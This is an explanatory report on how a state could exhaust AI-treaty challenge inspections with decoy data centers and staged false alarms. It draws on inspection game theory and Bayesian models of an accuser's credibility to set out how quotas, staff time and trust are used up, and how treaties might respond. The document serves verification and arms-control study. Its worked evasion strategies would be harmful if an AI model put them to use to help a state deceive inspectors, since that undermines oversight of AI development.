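# Decoy facilities and staged false alarms as a way to exhaust AI treaty inspections

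## How AI treaty inspections would work and how false leads could exhaust them

A treaty that limits AI development would need a way to check that its members comply. Most detailed proposals published so far rely partly on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site, declared or not, that another party suspects of hiding a violation. A state that meant to cheat could try to use up these inspections on false leads. It could construct buildings that look like secret data centers but hold nothing forbidden, or stage convoys, purchases and rumors for foreign intelligence services to pick up. Inspectors would then spend their visits on sites with no violation, and the governments that requested the visits would look unreliable the next time they raised an alarm.

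No AI treaty with inspections exists, but the vulnerability of inspections to false leads could affect whether states agree to one. As Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether anyone can verify it. States that expect inspections to fail have less reason to sign.

### What a treaty would limit

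Developers train a leading AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, usually thousands of them in one place, for weeks or months. Training also requires researchers, code and data, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes data centers and chips as the only input with a notable physical footprint. Very few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the fast memory used with them. Treaty proposals therefore tend to limit computation and count chips.

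One example of an AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first two members, would govern a coalition of states. Member states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia data-center chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared site open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the training limit, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need little more than a day.

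Inspectors under an AI treaty would have to check that declared computing follows the rules and that no undeclared computing exists, two jobs that the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats separately. Checking declared sites looks manageable, since *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that large AI data centers and chip factories would need roughly as many inspections as the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out at nuclear sites. Decoys and staged alarms would target the search for undeclared sites, where nobody knows in advance how many places will need to be inspected.

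### From a satellite image to a visit

States would first search remotely using national technical means, which are their own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. One image classifier they cite found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A data center a tenth of that size has chillers that match those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one a hundredth of that size fits into a 12-meter container.

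Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Inspectors would therefore have to visit even large sites in person. Scher and colleagues accept this, and suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter, because smelters draw as much power as a large data center and could conceal one.

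Article X of the draft treaty governs visits to suspected sites. Any party may request a challenge inspection based on "credible information" about dangerous AI activity. The Executive Council reviews the information and can ask for more, propose a visit or drop the matter. It must approve any visit by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and during that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. A party with a less serious concern can start under Article XI by asking the other side for an explanation, which is due within five days.

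Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention and capped challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one party's territory, a figure the Council can change by consensus. This cap is a passive inspection quota, which limits how many inspections a state must accept. Article X has no active quota, which would limit how many a state may carry out. All of a party's accusers therefore share the same 20 inspections, and the article does not exempt visits that find an empty building from the count.

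Because the Council has two members and decides by consensus, either can block any inspection, including one on its own soil. An American or Chinese government with a secret project could approve visits to its decoys, take credit for its openness, and refuse a visit to the real site. The refusal would look bad, though probably less so after a dozen inspections had found nothing. If inspections were triggered automatically, neither government could block them.

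How much inspectors can achieve with twenty visits a year depends on the quality of their leads. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated how many random visits it would take to catch a training run spread across the United States in 16-chip clusters, each hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 such clusters, and about 235,000 US sites draw enough power to hide one. A random visit would therefore have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a cluster, which is the base rate, or the share of examined sites that are real violations. Inspectors would need about 2,650 random visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. With twenty random visits a year, their chance over the same period would be about 2 percent.

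Parshall's setting also favors the inspector, who works in their own country and trusts the meters. A national government could manage the inspection load, since the US workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Foreign inspectors limited to twenty visits could not, so they would have to choose sites based on leads, which decoys and staged false alarms exploit.

### What false leads use up

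A cheating state could create false leads with decoy facilities and staged signals. A decoy facility is a site the state builds or alters to suggest a violation that isn't there, such as a warehouse with its own substation and a row of oversized chillers. A staged signal is suspicious-looking activity put on for observers, with or without a building. Trucks could arrive at night under guard, a shell company could order networking gear, or a supposed insider could come forward with a story. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be open to planted stories because it relies on whistleblowers and offers protection and asylum to those who act in good faith.

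Both tools aim to produce a false alarm, which is a warning of a violation that hasn't happened. Many false alarms would arise without anyone intending them. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts around the clock, much as a data center does. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists, among the limits of such monitoring, the difficulty of catching violations without setting off false alarms. A false alarm is induced if the accused party caused it on purpose. From outside, an induced alarm can be very hard to tell from an honest mistake, because installing too many chillers in a warehouse breaks no rule.

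Exhausting an inspectorate means using up its quota of inspections, staff time or credibility so that a real violation goes unexamined.

The drain on the inspection quota is the easiest to count. Under the draft, each decoy that draws a visit uses up 5 percent of that country's annual allowance. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A cheater using small clusters would hardly need decoys, because thousands of ordinary data centers already look similar. Decoys would help most with large clusters, where satellites detect every new site and innocent look-alikes are scarce, but they would also cost the most to build at that size.

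False leads use up staff time well before any inspector travels, because analysts have to assess every tip and image. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today but labor-intensive. How long a false lead occupies an inspection team depends on what is inside the building. Scher and colleagues note that a large data center is obvious to anyone standing in it, so an empty shell might need only a screening visit, a brief, low-access check to decide whether a full inspection is necessary. A hall of running, legal servers would take much longer, because the team would have to establish which chips were in the racks and, if any were AI chips, what they had been used for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The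 owner could also cite trade secrets and insist on managed access, meaning negotiated limits on what inspectors may see at a sensitive site.

Credibility is harder to measure and may be the most valuable of the three. Under the draft, a challenge inspection requires credible information, and Article XII lets states act against a suspected project on "credible evidence," with sanctions first and military strikes as a last resort. After several inspections that found only empty buildings, a Council member would have an easy excuse for refusing the next request, and the accuser's own analysts might hesitate to make one. The quota renews every year and an inspectorate can hire more people, but credibility lost to false alarms isn't restored on any schedule. Staged signals are well suited to damaging credibility, since a public accusation that falls apart can do harm even if no inspection takes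 place.

Decoys, which look like data centers but contain no forbidden chips, work differently from hiding a real site, and a careful cheat would probably do both. Hiding makes the real site less likely to produce a lead at all, whereas decoys leave that chance unchanged and surround the real lead with false ones. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied an extreme form of hiding, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They found power and cooling tractable but maintenance a severe obstacle, and concluded that a cheat would more likely go underground or disguise a data center as ordinary industry, such as a factory.

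Decoys help a state if it has a real violation elsewhere and the wasted visits keep inspectors away from it. They can also help a state that wants to discredit the inspectorate, for instance to get the inspection quota cut or to have a respectable excuse to leave the treaty. Otherwise, the state has spent money to make itself a suspect, under rules that allow others to bomb what they suspect. A state hiding a real project runs the same risk, because a rival that believes the decoy is real may attack it.

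### Where planning had got to by late 2026

By then the idea of a treaty had moved from research papers into politics, but there was still no treaty. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that on July 28, 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Skeptics hold that China could subvert any existing monitoring technology. The article answers that the US and China could simply place human inspectors inside each other's AI companies, and use chip-sales records, satellite images and electricity data to look for hidden projects. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to start buying time for AI control at their September meeting.

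The field of AI treaty verification is young. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes about 40 people at what was billed as the first workshop of its kind on the subject. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records more than 100 researchers and engineers at a meeting in May 2026, with sessions on cryptographic proofs, sensors and ways of rerunning a computation to check it. These are mostly tools for computers whose location inspectors already know. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three built on hardware and three on people, and caution that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced a serious attempt to defeat them. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence are the layers closest to ready, but a planted story would also enter most easily through them. Inspections may be put to a more modest use sooner.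 *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes on-site and video inspections to confirm that exported chips are where their buyers say they are, with safeguards against spoofed video.

Work on AI treaty inspections barely discusses decoys, and a published plan that covers decoys or staged signals in any detail is hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections, and found more attention to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones. They call active concealment under-investigated, but they mean hidden facilities rather than fake ones. They also leave aside who would run the inspections and what would trigger a response, which are the arrangements a campaign to exhaust inspectors would target. Article X of the draft treaty has no rule on deliberately false leads. The nearest clause forbids "deliberate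 concealment measures" that impede national technical means, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether building a fake facility counts as concealment.

The evidence on this tactic is indirect. Game theorists can calculate how an inspector should divide a fixed number of visits among real and fake targets, but they assume rational players, and governments may not act that way. Historical examples include maskirovka (the Soviet and Russian military term for concealment, imitation and disinformation used together), Iraq's long contest with UN inspectors, and several accusations that inspections failed to confirm. Those cases involved missiles, reactors and chemical agents, and the motives behind them are often disputed. Existing treaties show what quotas and penalties for abuse diplomats have agreed to. Studies of overloaded alarm systems measure how people react to many false warnings,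 but a nurse or computer-security analyst may face hundreds of alarms a day and an arms inspector perhaps twenty a year. Cost estimates deal with AI facilities directly, but they are for a kind of building that nobody is yet reported to have built.

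## Game theory of a limited inspection quota facing decoys

Game theorists began studying limited inspection quotas in the early 1960s because of nuclear testing. Seismographs pick up both underground explosions and earthquakes, and some tremors could be either. Under a test ban with on-site inspections, inspectors would have had more suspicious tremors than visits, and in 1963 American and Soviet negotiators were still arguing over how many visits to allow. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) date the first phase of the research to 1961–1968 and describe it as centered on the test ban. An AI inspectorate with twenty visits a year and a longer list of suspicious warehouses and night convoys would face much the same problem.

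### Dresher's game

The basic model comes from Dresher's 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. In a sequence of n suspicious events, the inspector may inspect m, and the state may commit a violation during at most one. At each event, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the state simultaneously decides whether to violate. The state sees every inspection, so it always knows how many remain. An inspection that coincides with a violation always exposes it.

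Dresher gave the inspector a score of +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one, and 0 if the state never violates. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) uses the same scores. The state's score is the negative of the inspector's. The value of the game, v(n,m), is the inspector's average score when both sides play as well as they can.

Two cases need no calculation. With no inspections left the state violates freely, so v(n,0) = −1. With an inspection for every remaining event the state has no safe moment and complies, so v(n,n) = 0. In between, the choices at the next event lead to these scores:

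| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | v(n−1, m−1) | +1 |
| Inspector holds back | v(n−1, m) | −1 |

Neither side can afford to be predictable. If the state knew that an inspection was coming it would comply, and if it knew that none was coming it would violate. The inspector therefore inspects with some probability p, chosen so that the average score is the same whatever the state does:

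p·v(n−1,m−1) + (1−p)·v(n−1,m) = p − (1−p) = 2p − 1

Solving for p gives

p = [1 + v(n−1,m)] / [2 + v(n−1,m) − v(n−1,m−1)]

and, since the value equals 2p − 1,

v(n,m) = [v(n−1,m) + v(n−1,m−1)] / [2 + v(n−1,m) − v(n−1,m−1)].

This agrees with the solution to the more general game in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) when the state is limited to one violation and the penalty for getting caught equals the reward for success. Von Stengel also found a non-recursive formula for the value, which is −C(n−1,m) divided by the sum C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

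With a single inspection and two events, the recursion uses v(1,1) = 0 and v(1,0) = −1, and gives (0 − 1)/(2 + 0 + 1) = −1/3. For three events it gives (−1/3 − 1)/(2 − 1/3 + 1) = −1/2, and for four events −3/5. In general the value with one inspection is −(n−1)/(n+1), which approaches −1 as the events multiply. Following both sides' best strategies through to the end also shows how often each outcome occurs:

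| Events | Value to inspector | Chance of inspecting the first event | Violation missed | Violation caught | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| 3 | −1/2 | 1/4 | 63% | 13% | 25% |
| 4 | −3/5 | 1/5 | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| 10 | −9/11 | 1/11 | 89% | 7% | 3% |

Each staged signal that inspectors cannot tell from a real one adds one to n, the number of events in the game. Suppose a state needs to make one night delivery of smuggled chips and the inspector has one inspection. If the state sends a single convoy, the inspector stops it, so the state gains nothing by trying. If the state sends three more convoys loaded with office furniture, and can choose which of the four carries the chips, the game has four events and the state gets away with the delivery 72 percent of the time. Most of the change comes from deterrence failing. The state hardly ever finds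 it worthwhile to comply, and inspectors catch it in only about one game in eight.

A larger quota helps, but mainly by raising the ratio of inspections to events. With the draft treaty's twenty inspections a year, von Stengel's formula gives the inspector a value of −0.11 for 40 events, −0.61 for 100 and −0.80 for 200. With one inspection and five events, the value is −0.67, so pooling twenty inspections across a hundred events is only slightly better than assigning one to each group of five.

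Part of the state's advantage comes from watching the inspectors. Avenhaus and Krieger compare Dresher's game with one in which both sides fix their plans in advance and learn nothing along the way. With four events and one inspection, the inspector's value is −3/5 in Dresher's game and −1/2 when plans are fixed. Inspectors cannot easily hide a visit from the country they are visiting, so a state under an AI treaty would probably have this advantage.

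Dresher also assumed that an inspection always catches a violation that it coincides with. Avenhaus and Krieger relax this by letting each inspection overlook a violation with some fixed probability. Small error rates worsen the inspector's score gradually. Above a threshold, which is one half when the stakes are equal, the state expects to gain even from a violation that coincides with an inspection, so it always violates, and the inspector can do no better than spread the visits evenly. Inspectors who cannot establish what a data center's legal-looking servers have computed might well overlook a forbidden training run more than half the time, in which case the state would have little need for decoys.

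### Sites that stay where they are

Unlike an event, a building stands for years. The simplest calculation for sites assumes that the state has already cheated and gives only the probability that inspectors find the violation. If one of n sites that look the same from outside is real, and inspectors pick k of them at random, they find the real one with probability k/n. Ferguson and Melolidakis show in *On the Inspection Game* that k/n is also the value of a version of Dresher's game in which the violator has to act at some point and the score is 1 for catching the violation and 0 for missing it. In that version, neither side gains from watching the other.

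With one real site, nine decoys and three visits, the chance of discovery is 3/10, or 30 percent. If the state has r real sites among the n, inspectors fail only when all k visits land on the others, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(n−r, k) / C(n, k).

With two real sites, eight decoys and three visits, the chance that inspectors visit at least one real site rises to 1 − C(8,3)/C(10,3) = 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent. Splitting a project between two buildings nearly doubles the risk of exposure, unless the state also builds more decoys.

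If the quota renews every year, inspectors can eventually check every site, because they don't need to return to buildings they have already cleared. With one real site among ten and three visits a year, they have a 30 percent chance of finding it by the end of the first year, 60 percent by the end of the second and 90 percent by the end of the third. They are certain to find it in the fourth year if they haven't already. On average, the search takes 5.5 visits, or a little under two years. Nine decoys would therefore only delay a persistent inspectorate from finding a permanent site, by at most n/k years, where n is the total number of sites and k is the number of visits a year.

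Whether that is enough depends on what the state is hiding. A secret missile force has to stay hidden for as long as the state wants to keep it, but a training run only has to stay hidden until it ends. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish even a run a hundred times the draft treaty's limit in only a few months, and the state could copy the model elsewhere before inspectors arrived. They might still find the chips and punish the state, but too late to prevent the run.

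The state could also stop the list from shrinking. If it can move its servers into a building that inspectors have just cleared, every site becomes suspect again, and the chance of discovery stays at 30 percent a year. The real cluster then has about a 24 percent chance of going undiscovered for four years, up from zero. Building three new decoys a year has the same effect if inspectors choose at random from everything standing. Inspectors can counter new decoys by visiting the oldest uncleared sites first, so that new buildings don't delay the inspection of an older real site. A real site that is itself new would still be inspected only after the older ones.

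### Two hundred missiles in four thousand shelters

American defense analysts studied a similar problem in detail around 1980. The United States planned to move its new MX intercontinental missiles among thousands of identical shelters, most of them empty, so that a Soviet attacker would not know where to aim. This complicated arms control, because if outsiders could not tell a full shelter from an empty one, the United States could hide extra missiles.

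Berinati and Henry (1980), in *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes*, compared three ways of choosing which shelters to inspect, assuming 4,000 shelters, 200 permitted missiles and between 20 and 200 illegal ones. In the one that performed best, a neutral party writes each shelter's number on a ball and seals the ball in a cover with a different number. Only the owner of the missiles knows which cover belongs to which shelter. The owner removes the 200 balls for its legal missiles, which declares the other 3,800 shelters empty. The inspectors then open shelters drawn at random from those 3,800. They never learn where the legal missiles are, and the owner must make its declaration before it knows which shelters they will open.

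The formula for r real sites, with n = 3,800, then gives the chance of finding an illegal missile. Berinati and Henry considered 20 to 200 illegal missiles, but the first row below applies their formula to only one.

| Illegal missiles | 20 shelters opened | 100 shelters opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 41% |
| 200 | 66% | over 99% |

Berinati and Henry thought that 100 inspections were probably tolerable in practice. They called the chances of detecting cheating with 200 illegal missiles surprisingly high for so few inspections, but doubted that anyone would accept the odds with only 20. Sampling works well against large-scale cheating but poorly against a few hidden items, even if inspectors open as many shelters as they reasonably can.

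For AI, this gives a state a reason not to spread its chips thinly. Twenty small clusters among 3,800 look-alikes would give inspectors with 100 visits a 41 percent chance of finding at least one, while a single large cluster would give them less than 3 percent. But large clusters are far easier to spot by satellite, which favors building small ones. A state could build small clusters that blend in among the many look-alikes, or build one large site and pay for convincing decoys around it.

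The study also considers an owner who cheats and lies about its deployment. In a second scheme, the neutral party sorts the shelters at random into 200 sets of 20, the owner declares how many missiles each set contains, and the inspector chooses which sets to open. An honest owner would expect about 71 sets to be empty. If an owner with 120 illegal missiles declared 71 empty sets, an inspector who opened one of them would expose the lie about 48 percent of the time. Declaring only 52 empty sets would cut that chance to about 30 percent, but it would look suspicious, because randomly sorting a legal force almost never produces so few. Berinati and Henry put the chance of as few as 59 empty sets at 0.4 percent. The owner could therefore safely hide only a small number of extra missiles this way.

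In the third scheme, inspectors open one shelter in each of several groups and search further wherever they find a missile. The scheme needs no list of missile locations, which helps secrecy, but an owner who knows the search plan can place illegal missiles where they are less likely to be found. With the same number of inspections, it caught fewer cheats than the sealed-ball scheme.

All these results depend on a fixed number of shelters that both sides have counted. The owner in Berinati and Henry's study could not add shelters, and they did not examine attempts to interfere with the random draw. An AI treaty could establish a similar agreed count for declared data centers, but the state decides how many buildings look like undeclared ones.

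### Choosing where to go

The fraction k/n assumes that inspectors choose sites at random, but real inspectorates would rather follow their best leads, which is dangerous when the state can fake them. In the example of ten sites and three visits, suppose inspectors always go to the three most suspicious buildings. The state then needs only three decoys that look slightly more suspicious than the real site to cut its chance of exposure that year from 30 percent to zero. If inspectors choose at random instead, the state can lower their chances only by adding more decoys. Inspectors could also divide their visits, using two for the strongest leads and one for a site drawn at random from the other eight. Even if decoys draw both of the first two visits, the random visit has a one in eight chance of finding the real site.

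Selecting inspection sites at random discards genuine information, and it works only when the list of suspected buildings is short.

Satellites and other national technical means will often be able to tell some decoys from real sites. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) argues that no single number can describe such a system, because an inspectorate could "detect" every violation by raising an alarm at everything. The description needs two rates: the share of real violations that trigger an alarm and the share of innocent cases that do. An inspectorate can trade one off against the other by requiring more or less evidence before it raises an alarm, and O'Neill calls the curve of possible trade-offs an identification curve.

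Suppose that remote monitoring has an 80 percent chance of flagging the real site and a one in three chance of flagging each of the nine decoys. Inspectors visit flagged sites first, choosing at random if there are more than they can visit, and spend any remaining visits on the rest. Even these fairly poor sensors raise the chance of finding the real site in three visits from 30 percent without monitoring to about 63 percent. But a flagged site has only about a 21 percent chance of being the real one, so most visits will still end at a decoy.

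A state that knew how the sensors worked would respond by spending more on its decoys, which raises the rate of false flags, or by making the real site look more ordinary, which lowers the rate of true flags. The second may be cheaper, because the state has to alter only one building. The calculation also assumes that sensor errors at different sites are independent. If all nine decoys copy one design and that design looks real in satellite images, all nine will probably pass as real.

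When several states are under suspicion, inspectors must also divide their visits among countries. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, studied the case of two countries. If each extra unit of effort in a country adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, inspectors should spread their effort across both countries in fixed shares. If each extra unit adds more, for instance because a few visits reveal nothing until combined with others, they should pick one country at random and concentrate their effort there.

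When states share an inspection quota, decoys in one country can make a violation in another harder to detect. If an inspectorate has 20 visits to split between two states with 20 suspicious sites each, ten visits to each state give a 50 percent chance of finding a single real site there. If one state then adds 60 decoys, the inspectorate has 100 sites to cover, and keeping the odds equal lowers the chance to 20 percent in both states, even though the second built nothing. The draft treaty avoids this problem for the quota by setting a separate limit for each party, but the problem would still arise with the inspectorate's staff, who have a limited number of working days to divide among all parties.

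### Announcing the plan

Inspectors might do better by giving up some secrecy. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) points out that an inspector can announce in advance the probabilities with which it will inspect, while a state that has promised to comply can hardly announce the probability with which it will cheat.

Maschler also dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other's gain. Even when an inspector catches a violation, the treaty has failed, so both sides would have preferred compliance. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector publicly commits to a probability of inspecting each event, the best probabilities are the same as in the unannounced strategy, and the state's best reply is to comply as long as any inspection remains.

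An announcement can help the inspector considerably. With four events, one inspection, and a caught violation scored as −1/2 for the inspector and −1 for the state, the inspector averages −0.86 without an announcement and −0.60 with one. The state does equally well either way. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended the approach to inspections that can raise false alarms and found that, under reasonable assumptions, the state still behaves legally.

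Under a fixed quota, however, the state complies only until the inspections run out. In the example, the wheel assigns the single inspection to each of the first three events with probability 1/5 and to the last with probability 2/5. The inspection is therefore used before the last event with probability 3/5, and the state then violates with no risk of inspection. With ten events, this probability rises to 9/11. A state facing an announced quota would never need to gamble. It could stage as many harmless events as it liked, so it would wait until the inspectors had used up their visits and then cheat.

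Decoys can exhaust a quota because the number of inspections is fixed. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspection, using a public randomizing device. If every suspicious event had a 10 percent chance of being inspected, adding a hundred decoys would not change the chance for the real event. This would deter cheating as long as the chance of inspection exceeded the reward for success divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. That threshold is one half if the reward and penalty are equal, and one tenth if the penalty is nine times the reward. Decoys would still cost the inspectorate money, because at a 10 percent chance, 100 events would lead to about 10 inspections and 1,000 events to about 100.

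### When the violator makes the events

The scores in these games are assumptions, because nobody knows how a government would weigh a secret lead in AI against sanctions or an air strike. The results depend heavily on them. With one inspection and four events, the state's expected gain is 3/5 of the reward for a successful violation if the penalty for getting caught equals that reward, 3/4 if there is no penalty, and about 1/4 if the penalty is nine times the reward. In von Stengel's solution, more events help the violator whatever the penalty, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The search formula for standing sites is a safer guide because it doesn't use scores.

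A more serious gap for this subject is that none of these games lets the violator choose how many false events to stage. In Dresher's basic game, nature or ordinary business supplies a fixed number of events and the state only chooses when to use one, although Dresher warned in 1962 that a cheat might tamper with the collection from which inspectors draw their sample. Von Stengel lists a random number of "suspicious events" as a possible extension, which would make the number uncertain without putting it under the state's control. The false alarms that Avenhaus and Krieger analyze are mistakes by the inspector that harm both sides, whereas a state running decoys would welcome false alarms, particularly if they also damaged its accuser's credibility.

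A rough model assigns a cost to each staged event. With one inspection, going from n events to n + 1 raises the state's expected gain by 2/[(n+1)(n+2)] of the value of a successful violation. The third event adds 1/6 of that value, the fourth 1/10 and the eleventh only 1/66. A state that counted its costs would stop once the next event cost more than it added, so the number of staged events would be limited even if each one were cheap.

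That calculation assumes the inspector knows how many events are coming, but an unexpected event helps the state far more than an expected one. Suppose the inspector has one inspection and expects two events. Under the best strategy for two events, the inspector examines the first with probability 1/3 and otherwise examines the second, so no inspection is left for a third. If the inspector had known about the third event, it would have raised the state's expected gain from 1/3 to 1/2. As a surprise, it raises the gain to 1, because the state can wait for the third event. An inspectorate that paced its quota by last year's number of alarms would be vulnerable to this strategy.

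The first decoy buildings help a state least. If inspectors can make 20 visits a year, a state with one real site and 19 decoys gains only some delay within the year, because inspectors can visit all 20 sites. Another 20 decoys lower the yearly chance of discovery to 50 percent, and it takes 160 more to reach 10 percent. The state must therefore build 19 decoys before any more can lower its yearly chance of discovery, and the cost of those 19 depends on the price of a convincing empty data center.

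## Models of what false alarms do to the accuser and to the accused

A state that cannot afford nineteen decoys may still gain from two or three, because the accuser also loses credibility each time inspectors find an empty building. Other governments usually cannot check the accuser's intelligence, so they judge it by whether its accusations prove correct.

### How empty inspections damage an accuser

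Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives a rough idea of how fast trust can fall. Suppose third parties think there is a 0.8 chance that an accuser is careful. A careful accuser is right 70 percent of the time and a careless one 20 percent, so inspectors find nothing in 30 percent of the careful accuser's cases and 80 percent of the careless one's. After one empty inspection, the chance that the accuser is careful is

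(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60.

Repeating the step with 0.60 as the starting point gives 0.36 after a second empty inspection and 0.17 after a third.

The result changes if observers suspect that the accused state is staging evidence. If they believe that even a careful accuser facing decoys would be right only 40 percent of the time, an empty building is weak evidence about the accuser, and the first one lowers their confidence in the accuser only from 0.8 to 0.75. The table shows both cases, along with the chance that the next accusation is right.

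| Empty inspections so far | Accuser is careful (no staging suspected) | Next accusation is right | Accuser is careful (staging expected) | Next accusation is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.80 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.75 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 38% | 0.69 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 29% | 0.63 | 33% |

The tactic therefore does much less harm to an accuser's reputation once observers expect it. But the last column starts at 36 percent instead of 60, because observers who expect decoys discount every lead from the beginning. A government asked to approve an inspection could say it doubts the accusation even though it fully trusts the accuser.

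Most observers would probably fall somewhere in between. If they think staging is as likely as not, three empty inspections lower the 0.8 to 0.49. Their starting opinions also matter. Among observers who don't suspect staging, an ally that starts at 0.95 falls to 0.5 after three empty inspections, and a skeptic that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.05.

An accuser can recover, because in the example without staging one confirmed violation outweighs one empty inspection. Two confirmed violations after three failures would raise the 0.17 to 0.72. But the accuser needs other governments to approve more inspections, and they now have less reason to. The calculation also treats each accusation as independent. If all three failed accusations came from one dishonest informant, they should count as a single mistake, but outsiders may never learn their source.

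### Why better monitoring can leave more doubt

An accuser's success rate also depends on how often the other side cheats, so it is a poor measure of the accuser's care. O'Neill worked out a version of this problem in response to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to be as unambiguous as possible.

In O'Neill's model, one government monitors and the other decides whether to violate. The monitoring government doesn't know how tempted the other is, and treats every level of temptation between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its monitoring system gives a reading of either "guilty" or "innocent," and it then decides whether to accuse. O'Neill compares two systems, with each side playing its best strategy:

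| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" reading when the state violates | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" reading when the state complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state violates | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of a violation after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of a violation after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

The improved system makes fewer mistakes of both kinds and deters most cheating. Because the other side now rarely cheats, a "guilty" reading leaves the government less certain of guilt than one from the original system did. The government accuses after only about 62 percent of "guilty" readings, compared with all of them under the original system.

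If violations fell further, to say 2 percent of cases, only about 13 percent of the improved system's "guilty" readings would be correct. A government that requested an inspection after each of these readings would have a worse record than the careless accuser in the earlier example, even though its monitoring system was excellent and the treaty was working. Third parties who judged it by its record alone would draw the wrong conclusion, and a state that wanted to discredit it would need few decoys.

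### How readily an inspector should accuse

O'Neill's model has no decoys, but a state that stages signals effectively raises the false-alarm rate. Several inspection models cover the effects of a higher rate on both sides. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) begins with a state that complies as long as inspections are likely enough to catch a violation.

Avenhaus then lets an inspection of a compliant state raise a false alarm with probability α, which costs both sides something. Perfect compliance is no longer stable. If the state always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would do better to stop inspecting, and the state would then have every reason to cheat. When neither side can gain by changing its own behavior, the state violates with probability

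eα / [eα + g(1−β)],

where e is the cost of a false alarm to the inspector, g is what the inspector saves by detecting a violation instead of missing it, and 1−β is the chance of detection. Suppose g is twice e and inspectors detect 80 percent of violations. Raising α from 10 to 40 percent then raises the chance of cheating from 6 to 20 percent. Decoys would probably raise e as well, since a government that has already embarrassed itself pays more for its next mistake.

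False alarms also weaken deterrence because they lead accusers to punish states that comply. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a government that sees an unreliable signal of an attack and must decide whether to retaliate, and against whom. A potential attacker weighs how much attacking would raise its chance of suffering retaliation. The same logic applies to treaty violations. If an accuser imposes sanctions after every alarm, and alarms follow 80 percent of violations but only 10 percent of innocent cases, violating raises the chance of sanctions by 70 percentage points. If staged signals raise the alarm rate in innocent cases to 50 percent, the difference shrinks to 30 points, even though the accuser imposes sanctions more often.

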